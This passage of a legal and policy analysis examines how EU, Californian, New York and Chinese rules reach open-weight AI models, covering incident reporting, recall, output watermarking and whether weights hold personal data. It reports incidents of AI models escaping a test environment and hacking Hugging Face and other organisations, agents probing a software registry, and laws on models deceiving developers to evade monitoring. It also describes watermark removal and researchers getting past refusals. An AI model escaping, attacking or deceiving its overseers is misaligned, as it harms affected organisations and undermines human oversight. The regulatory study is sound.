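Deadlines that depend on awareness could reward developers for not looking. The Code counters this in Measure 3.5, which requires monitoring after release, and in Measure 9.1, which covers the search for serious incidents. A developer has to consider the methods they list, several of which work without access to anyone's prompts:

- forms and anonymous channels for reporting problems
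- payments to people who find faults
- searches of software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media
- police and media reports, research papers and incident databases
- tests by outside researchers and other companies.

Measure 9.1 also requires developers to tell users, modifiers and firms that build products how to report an incident. The obvious place for Firm A to put these instructions is the page where people download the weights. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has its own reporting channel for firms that build on models, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Host B could use the reporting channel if it suspected that Firm A was ignoring a fault.

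These methods detect some harms better than others. Researchers may notice if criminals start selling a tool built on Firm A's model, or if many people post the same strange answer. A single wrong dose in a hospital is much harder to find, because the staff may blame a colleague or never connect the injury to the software.

If Firm A also runs a chatbot on the same model, the Code requires it to include the chatbot in its monitoring. Firm A can then warn people who run the weights elsewhere about problems it finds in the chatbot. If chatbot users find a prompt that makes the model give dangerous advice, the same prompt will probably work on the downloaded version. But Firm A learns little this way about uses that its chatbot blocks, which are the ones most likely to move to a private copy.

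Outside evaluators are especially useful for open weights because they can start testing on the day of release without permission. Under Measure 3.5, developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. For a hosted model, that delay gives the company time to fix the fault before attackers learn about it. A publisher of open weights can prepare a corrected version in the same period, but when it announces the fix, it also tells attackers which copies are vulnerable.

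The Code's definition of monitoring covers the period until the developer retires the model from the market. Under this definition, Firm A could apparently stop monitoring once it deletes its upload, even if thousands of copies are still in use. But a purposive reading, which the Code itself calls for, would require Firm A to continue for some time, particularly if it withdrew the model because of a fault.

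### Withdrawal and recall

The Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available (Article 3(17)). It defines recall as a measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it (Article 3(16)). Article 93 uses both terms for models, letting the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk.

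According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider's commitments legally binding if the provider offers them in a formal dialogue.

A host can both withdraw and recall a model by switching off the service, because nobody can use the model afterwards. Withdrawing published weights is only partly effective. Firm A can delete the files from its repository page, which stops most new users, but other people may have uploaded copies elsewhere. Article 93 is directed at providers, and neither the repository nor the people who re-uploaded the files are providers. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for orders against illegal content on hosting platforms, but it is unclear whether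 withdrawn weights would count as illegal content.

Recall is harder still, because a publisher can't switch off weights that others have downloaded. Firm A could ask operators to delete the model, but the Apache licence is irrevocable, so they can lawfully refuse. A developer could write a licence that requires users to stop running a recalled version. The Commission might accept such a clause as a proportionate safety restriction in an open-source licence, but it hasn't addressed the question. To enforce the clause, the developer would still have to find the operators who ignored it.

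Because the Act defines recall by its aim, a publisher could arguably comply by taking every reasonable step to reach operators, even if many copies stayed in use. That reading avoids demanding the impossible, but it also means a publisher can satisfy an order to recall weights while the danger remains. The Commission would therefore be unwise to rely on recall when judging whether a capable open model is safe enough. Measure 4.2 of the Code, which also relies on withdrawal and recall, has the same weakness.

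National market surveillance authorities can also reach some operators by acting against AI systems that present a risk. These could include Host B's public chat page or a tool that Clinic C uses. The authorities would need to know that the system exists and which model it contains.

The chairmen's foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. Deleting a model is much cheaper, but its copies can be harder to find than the equipment, which had a location and an owner.

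### A dangerous fault in Firm A's model

Suppose Clinic C runs Firm A's published model, and on March 3 a child dies after the model gives a doctor the wrong dose. The clinic investigates, and on April 12 it tells Firm A which model it was using.

Firm A trained this model with 6×10^24 FLOP, and the Commission hasn't designated the model as having systemic risk. Article 55 therefore doesn't apply, and the AI Act doesn't require Firm A to report the death. Clinic C may have to report it under medical device law if its tool counts as a medical device, and Article 73 leaves most incidents with such devices to that law. Firm A should still correct the model, put the new version on its API, publish the new weights and warn downloaders. A repeated or very serious fault could lead the Commission to designate the model or to act under Article 93, which also covers models without systemic risk.

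Suppose the model was Firm A's successor, trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, and Firm A has signed the Code. Its ten days start on April 12, so the initial report is due by April 22, fifty days after the death. If the incident is still unresolved, the first update is due within four weeks of that report, by May 20 at the latest. Firm A has to ask the clinic for the prompt, the exact version and any changes the clinic made, then find out whether other versions share the fault, including those on its API.

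If the clinic had used the API, Firm A still wouldn't have learned of the death before April 12, but it could have found the doctor's question the same day and searched for similar ones.

If the clinic had never contacted Firm A, neither case would have led to a report. The reporting duty that applies above 10^25 FLOP therefore helps most when operators keep records and know whom to tell. A publisher can encourage both by explaining on its download page what to save after an incident and where to send it.

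### California and New York

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws for frontier developers. Both laws focus on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so neither would cover Firm A's successor.

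California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, because it lets people copy and modify the model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used similar wording and covered making a model "foreseeably available" for those purposes. The EU treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, which has the same result less directly.

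SB 53 requires developers to report four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
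- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also gives the public a way to report incidents, which matters for open weights because an operator or victim may know more than the developer.

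New York's June 2025 bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or having reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's but kept the 72-hour limit. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

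New York's original approach to the theft of model weights was better than SB 53's, which doesn't make theft alone reportable. The authorities need to know about stolen weights before the thief uses them. The EU Code's five-day reporting limit applies once a theft amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53's theft rules mostly stop applying once a developer publishes the weights under a permissive licence, because the licence lets anyone copy or modify them. Someone who strips the safeguards from an Apache-licensed model hasn't made an "unauthorised" modification, so a resulting injury would have to fall under another part of the law to be reportable. It is also unclear how the loss-of-control category applies to a downloaded model, because the law doesn't specify whether the developer or the operator must have lost control.

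### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could enforce the model rules from August 2, 2026, soon after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On July 31, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff.

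OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) helps explain the doubt, since it doesn't mention hacking and covers an attack only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The Code, by contrast, has a specific deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Under SB 53, an attack like the Hugging Face one with no injuries would probably be reportable only if it met the deception test.

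In September, independent researchers disclosed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI had its own records of these agents, yet outsiders disclosed the case. A publisher of weights has no such records, so it depends even more on outside researchers.

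The Commission has stepped up its requests since August. Its first formal requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11, spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

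The Commission sent both companies more questions in November. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of these accounts describes a fine, a withdrawal or a recall, and none names an open-weight model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't say which companies received the August requests, so they could include an open-weight developer. Fortune listed DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, among the companies that the enlarged AI Office would monitor.

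The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic also raise a legal question that published weights mostly avoid, which is whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). When a developer publishes weights in the EU as a commercial supply, the model is clearly on the market. But evidence is harder to get for published weights, because it sits on computers that the developer doesn't control and the Commission may not know about.

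## Notices to users and marking of AI output

Article 50 of the AI Act, which aims to protect people from deception, applies to AI systems of any size and places duties on whoever provides or uses them. The Act's incident rules for models, by contrast, apply only to providers of the most capable ones.

### Who owes each duty

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The system's provider |
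| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | The system's provider |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | The deployer |
| Disclose deepfakes and some published text | The deployer |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn, by the start of the first conversation, that they are talking to a machine, unless this is already obvious. A line in the terms of use isn't enough. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose whom it is acting for.

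The marking duty covers audio, images, video and text. A provider must add a mark that software can read and give people a way to check for it. Source code, spelling corrections and translations are exempt, but summaries are not. A narrow exemption also covers technical output that stays inside an organisation. Clinic C might rely on it for internal documentation, but not for patient letters that its system drafts.

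A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. Deployers must disclose deepfakes clearly, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal purposes aren't deployers, so someone who posts a deepfake on social media as a private individual doesn't have to disclose it under Article 50. The provider of the system that made the deepfake must still mark it.

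### What this means for someone who publishes only weights

The exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the duties in Article 50, so a developer who publishes a complete chatbot under the Apache licence still has to build in the notice and the marking.

If Firm A publishes only its weights, it has no duty to notify users or mark output, whatever licence it uses, because weights aren't an AI system. The Commission only encourages model providers to add marking at the model level. If Firm A also puts a demonstration chat page online, it provides an AI system and has both duties for that page.

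Host B owes both duties for its own public chat page. It can rely on a watermark that Firm A has built into the model, but it remains responsible for showing that the watermark meets the legal standard. Clinic C is the provider of the system it built for its doctors, so it must consider both duties even though nobody else uses it. The clinic can't argue that it lacks the skill to add a mark, because the Commission judges technical feasibility objectively and not by each provider's resources. The cost of a solution does count, however.

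Publishing weights also changes who enforces the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore supervise Firm A's chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise Host B's chat page, even if their answers were identical. The maximum fine is the same as under the model rules, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower.

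The Commission identifies one case in which a model developer might have to provide marking at the model level. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, and marking may be part of how they do so. If Firm A's successor model could produce convincing disinformation on a large scale, the AI Office could ask why Firm A had published it without marking.

### When the duties apply

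Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave providers of generative systems already on the market by then until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, as the law firm COBALT (2026) explains. The delay covered only the marking duty, so users of existing chatbots still had to be told from August that they were dealing with an AI. The delay has now ended, and the same duties apply to old and new systems.

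Nobody has to mark content that an AI system generated before August 2. But a deployer who publishes an AI-written article on a matter of public interest after that date has to disclose that AI wrote it, even if the article was generated before then.

The delay depended on when the system, not the model, reached the market. If Host B launched a chat page in September 2026 with weights that Firm A had published in 2025, it had to mark its output immediately. Under the model rules, by contrast, a new version can benefit from the date of the original pre-training run.

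The guidelines aren't binding. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, which was to happen once every language version was ready. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes them as adopted and, as of November 5, offered them in 23 of the EU's 24 languages.

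### What the marking code asks of model developers

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to help providers and deployers show that they comply with Article 50. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models.

The first draft of the code, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight developers should encode marks in the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version of June 2026 only encourages model providers to build in watermarks and to supply a detection tool before release. Slaughter and May (2026) call this a significant change and note that it fits Article 50, whose duties apply only at the system level.

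I think the drafters were right to drop the duty, because a code that explains a law shouldn't impose duties on people the law leaves out. If the EU wants marks in published weights, it should amend the Act.

Model providers can sign the code voluntarily, in which case its commitments apply to the model. For most content that people can share online, signatories commit to at least two marks:

- digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file that indicates whether AI made or altered it
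- an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories may also log or fingerprint outputs, keeping a record to compare later content against, but this isn't sufficient on its own. They must generally offer free detection, and by February 2, 2027 they must give people a way to find the right detector without trying every company's tool, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

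Signatories to the code must normally forbid users to remove metadata marks. For a model released under a free and open-source licence, they need only alert users in the documentation, so they don't have to add a restriction to the licence.

When software runs locally and can't keep secret keys safe, the code also relaxes its rules on protecting the keys that sign the metadata. If a developer ships a key inside a program that runs on other people's computers, anyone who extracts it can put a genuine-looking signature on anything.

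### Who has signed

The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the code had 266 organisations as of November 18, 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The provider section's signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, all of which have published weights. Anthropic has also signed.

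The list doesn't include the leading Chinese open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI), Amazon or Hugging Face. These companies may comply in other ways, and those that publish only weights have no duties under Article 50.

A signature is also weak evidence about downloadable models, because the list doesn't show whether a company signed for its models or only for its own systems. Mistral signed, for example, but its published weights may not contain a watermark.

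### Where a mark can go

| Where someone adds the mark | When a stranger runs the weights |
|---|---|
| In the weights, through training | It stays until someone changes the weights enough to remove it |
| In the software that runs the model | It appears only if the stranger uses that software and leaves the marking step in place |
| On the host's server | It is missing |

Signed metadata, logs and many image watermarks belong in the last two rows, because ordinary software adds them after the model produces its output. Most text watermarks are added during generation. The software that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding fragments to divide the vocabulary in half, then slightly raises the probabilities of one half. Readers shouldn't notice the change, but a detector with the key can count how many fragments come from the favoured half.

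If a text has n fragments and g of them are from the favoured half, the detector calculates:

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A higher z means the count is less likely to be chance. Suppose 130 of a text's 200 fragments are favoured, when 100 would be expected without a watermark. Then z is 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts would have a count that high. In a text of 40 fragments with the same share favoured, 26, z is only 1.9, and about one in 25 unwatermarked texts would have a count that high. For this reason, the code exempts very short text, accepts that watermarks in longer plain text may be unreliable, and allows signatories to restrict text detectors to verified experts.

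The favouring happens in the software, so the weights don't include it. If Firm A watermarks its API this way and also publishes the model, Clinic C will get unmarked text from its own copy unless it adds a watermark itself. The same is true of images. *The Stable Signature*, a 2023 paper by Fernandez and colleagues, notes that users of the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

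### How durable are marks in the weights?

A developer can train a model to watermark its own output, so that the mark appears whatever software runs the model. Fernandez and colleagues did this for images by fine-tuning the decoder, which produces the final pixels. Their detector still recognised more than 90% of the images after nine-tenths of each had been cropped away, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

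That test changed the images but not the model. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning the model removed the watermark while keeping the quality of the images. The two results are compatible, because a watermark can survive edits to an image and still disappear when someone fine-tunes the model.

Text watermarks have the same weakness. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues trained models to produce watermarked text with ordinary software, but the watermark faded when they fine-tuned the models on normal text. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing methods against common changes to open models, including fine-tuning, merging and reducing the precision of the weights. None of the methods proved durable.

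People modify models every day for ordinary reasons. Firm D could erase Firm A's watermark by fine-tuning the model on customer service records, without knowing that the watermark existed. Newer watermarking methods may last longer, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a mark in published weights will survive modification.

A weak mark would still be useful, because many people run models without changing them and because it would help Host B meet its own duty. However, people may treat unmarked content as authentic when it could have come from a modified model.

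### The gap for private use

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, urged the drafters to keep the marking measure for open weights. It argued that individual and informal use of open weights carries no duty anywhere in the chain, and that people who spread disinformation can exploit this. It proposed that developers add marks in training, fine-tuners preserve them where feasible, and hosting platforms make sure that the models they distribute have them.

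The argument is slightly too broad, because many people run downloaded models with a ready-made application that someone else supplies. If the application is supplied commercially, even for free, it is an AI system and its provider must build in marking. But a user can delete the marking step from an open-source application, or write a few lines of code to run the weights directly, and the Act doesn't give anyone a practical way to stop this.

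WITNESS is right that people who want to deceive others, the group that matters most for disinformation, will choose unmarked models. Durable marks in every future release wouldn't affect the unmarked models already in circulation, so WITNESS's proposal would mainly increase the share of ordinary content that carries a mark.

### California's duties on licensors and download platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, regulates the distribution of models more directly. The state passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 also starts to apply. The law covers anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

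These providers must offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. They must also put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The law doesn't cover text, so Firm A's language model wouldn't be covered unless it also generated other media. Where feasible, the hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A fixed mark in the weights could identify the model, but recording when someone made a picture requires software.

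If a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add the disclosures. A provider that discovers a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Providers face penalties of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general and other public lawyers can ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system.

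From January 1, 2027, AB 853 prohibits websites and applications that let Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems from knowingly offering a system that doesn't put the law's disclosures into its content. The EU has no equivalent duty. Article 50 imposes no duty on a repository that only stores weights, and the European Commission encourages online platforms to preserve marks on the content they carry but doesn't require it.

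The platform duty applies before people download anything, which makes it more promising than trying to reach each copy later. But weights alone don't add a disclosure to their output unless someone has trained a mark into them. A strict reading would therefore make it risky to host many image models as bare weights, even if every application built on them added the disclosures. A looser reading would accept weights that come with marking software, though users could discard the software. The word "knowingly" also limits the duty, because a repository with millions of models can't test them all and may not know which ones lack marks.

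### Can a developer revoke a public licence?

A provider can carry out the revocation duty when it knows who the customer is. If Firm A licenses an image generator to an advertising company and learns that the company has removed the disclosures, Firm A can send a revocation notice within 96 hours, and the company then has to stop using the system. If the company uses the model through an API, Firm A can also cut off its access.

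A developer covered by SB 942 can't publicly release a system under the Apache licence and also meet the law's duties on licensors, because that licence is irrevocable and doesn't require users to preserve disclosures. The developer would need a licence with a disclosure clause and a right to revoke.

The European Commission hasn't settled whether a clause banning the removal of watermarks is among the safety restrictions that the AI Act's open-source exemption allows. A developer that includes such a clause to comply with California law could therefore lose its exemption from some of the EU's documentation duties.

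The second problem, as with recall, is that a developer can't find most of the people who run its weights, and revoking a licence doesn't delete their copies.

Still, revocation could matter for companies that build on public weights. A host that sells images from a model stripped of its disclosure feature has an address and customers, and outsiders can test its output for the missing disclosure. If the developer revokes the licence, the host can't plausibly claim to be using the model lawfully. The revocation duty is therefore best understood as a rule about identifiable businesses. California's law would be more effective if it applied the disclosure duty directly to hosts of all sizes, since they control the servers, where marks are easiest to add.

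### China's service-based alternative

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, follow that approach. They apply to the same public services as China's other rules on generative AI. Providers must add visible or audible labels to content that might mislead, and hidden labels to file metadata. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep records for at least six months.

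The measures also require social media and other content platforms to check the metadata of uploads and warn viewers when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling materials. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

Under these rules, Host B would have to label the output of a public service built on Firm A's weights, but Firm A would have no duty for publishing them. Content from a private copy might reach a platform with no metadata, but the platform could still flag it if the user declares it or the platform finds other signs of AI generation. Neither method depends on a watermark surviving in the weights, but the second requires platforms to recognise unmarked content, and the EU code's drafters didn't consider such forensic detection mature enough to meet Article 50's standard.

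## Whether weights count as personal data under the GDPR

A model trained on web pages, forum posts and customer records may retain details about the people in them. The GDPR clearly covers the training, since the developer handles those people's data at that stage. Authorities have disagreed about whether it also covers the finished weights.

### What depends on the answer

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It regulates the "processing" of such data, which includes storing it, copying it and making it available to others. If Firm A's weights contain personal data, Firm A processes that data by uploading the model, Host B by copying the files to its servers, and Clinic C by keeping them on a disk, even if nobody at the clinic runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights for work may become a controller, the GDPR's term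 for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for the processing, must keep the data secure and must inform the people concerned. The GDPR does not apply to a hobbyist who uses the model only for private purposes.

Article 25(2) would be especially hard for a publisher to satisfy. It requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention. A public download gives that access. Much, but not all, of the data will already have been on the open web, and some people will have deleted their pages since.

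If the weights contain no personal data, everyone can store and share them as freely as other software, though the GDPR would still apply to prompts and answers about real people. Whether the weights count as personal data also affects what people can demand when they ask for erasure, and whether a firm that builds on a model must check how the developer trained it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, which compares the competing views in *Do LLMs actually store data?*, expects that check to take considerable effort.

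### What models memorise

Researchers usually show that a model's weights have retained training text (memorisation) by getting the model to output it (extraction). In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs that they suspected were memorised from GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights OpenAI had published. They confirmed that 604 of them repeated training text word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

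Later studies measure how strongly a model has memorised a particular text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They took passages of 100 text fragments and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50, would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

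Each factor is the probability of one correct fragment. Even if the model gave every correct fragment a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. They checked the method on books published after the models were trained and found almost nothing except copyright notices and famous quotations.

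Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data. The results for individual books varied much more:

| Model | Book | Share of the book in passages with p of at least 1% | Share with p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
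| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

A model that memorizes little on average can therefore still have memorized a particular work almost completely. This matters for privacy too, because a person whose address is in the weights is not protected by the model's failure to memorize a million others.

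Hosting doesn't prevent recovery. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four hosted models in August and September 2025. Their best results for the same Harry Potter book were:

| Hosted model | Share recovered almost word for word | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
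| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the text on request, while the researchers had to get around refusals by the other two models. The figures are not a ranking of the models, because the settings differed. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old.

The two studies show what each kind of access allows, but they measure different things, so their percentages don't show whether open or hosted models leak more. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probability of every fragment because they had the weights. Ahmed and colleagues saw only answers, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The companies hosting the models could also respond to the findings. Ahmed and colleagues warned them 90 days before publishing, and by the end of November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its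 app, though the method still worked on some of the systems in December. Meta can't withdraw copies of Llama that other people hold.

### Names and addresses instead of novels

Results for novels don't carry over directly to personal data, because famous books probably appear many times in training data, while a private person's phone number may appear once.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tested GPT-J and GPT-Neo, two older open-weight families. When prompted with the text that preceded an email address in its training data, GPT-J completed the address correctly 16% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for phone numbers. Longer prompts recovered more. The smallest GPT-Neo model tested produced 96 addresses with 50 tokens of context and almost twice as many with 200.

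*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) questions how much of this leakage is real memorisation. It distinguishes three cases:

- verbatim memorisation, where the model completes a detail from the text that came just before it in training
- associative memorisation, where related information, such as the person's name, is enough
- extractable memorisation, where the model reveals a detail after a general request, such as one for some phone numbers.

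Associative memorisation seems the most worrying for privacy, because a stalker knows the victim's name but not the web page the model learned from. It is also the easiest to confuse with guessing, since a model given a person's name and employer may work out the email address from the company's usual format without having seen it.

Fine-tuning adds a separate risk, because the examples often come from a company's own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a detail appeared in the data poorly predicted whether a model memorised it. In a test of Llama 3.2 1B on financial data, recovery rates differed systematically between seven languages. If Firm D fine-tunes a model on customer service records, it can't assume that the model hasn't memorised the details of a customer who wrote only once. A privacy test in English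 may also miss leaks in Polish.

### The European test for anonymous models

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) is the main statement on AI models from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and the authorities must decide case by case whether it is.

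A model whose purpose is to provide data about people in its training set can never be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

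The authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. This phrase comes from the GDPR's recitals, and the EDPB lists objective factors for applying it:

- the training data, the model and the training method
- the context in which the developer releases the model
- other information that could help identify someone, and the cost and time needed to get it
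- the technology available now and how it is developing.

The second factor separates published weights from other models. An unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a public model, whereas only employees can reach an internal one. The EDPB accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions in the two cases and expect different levels of testing. But a company can't assume its internal model is safe, because the EDPB wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model and people who might get hold of it without permission.

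Public release matters partly because it lets people query a model more times. If a model reveals a detail with probability p each time someone asks, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a host that cuts off a suspicious user after 100 attempts limits that chance to about 10%. A person who runs the weights at home can ask 5,000 times, which raises it to over 99%. That person might still not know which of the 5,000 answers was true, so the calculation doesn't settle the legal question. But a developer can't call the likelihood insignificant without considering who can ask and how often.

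Filters on a model's answers protect only against extracting personal data through queries. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction by someone with access to the model. Refusal training has the same weakness, because someone who downloads the weights can undo it.

### Evidence a developer must keep

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that a developer took effective steps to make its model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has breached this duty. A developer that ran no tests therefore can't rely on the absence of known leaks as proof that its model is anonymous.

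The EDPB would like the file to contain:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one
- advice from the company's data protection officer
- the steps taken to keep personal data out of the model, for each source of training data
- test reports that state who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- the information given to firms that deploy the model, including any remaining risks.

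Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks that the testers tried. The European Data Protection Board also looks at how the developer prepared the data, such as whether it removed irrelevant personal data before training. It considers methods such as differential privacy too, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the weights.

Firm A has to do most of this work before release. Tools are also scarce, because researchers usually write privacy attacks for scientific papers rather than for routine use by companies. In June 2025 France's CNIL and three partners began an 18-month project, described in CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), to build a common software library for such tests.

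### The Hamburg argument

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It concludes that language models store no personal data, so keeping one on a server isn't processing under the GDPR.

The main argument against treating weights as personal data is based on how models process text. Software first splits the text into fragments called tokens, and training adjusts the relationships between them. In the Hamburg Commissioner's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments identifies anyone, and the model records only that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has treated data such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal because they serve to point to a particular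 person or thing. In the Commissioner's view, tokens and the relationships between them do not serve that purpose.

The Commissioner also doubts that a successful extraction attack proves that a model stores personal data. The model may produce a true statement by coincidence. Attacks take expertise, time and, for checking the results, access to the training data, and they may be illegal in Germany. This matters because the Court counts only lawful means that don't demand disproportionate effort.

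On this view, a person can demand access, correction or erasure only for a system's inputs and outputs, and a developer's unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for others to use the model. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar view in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

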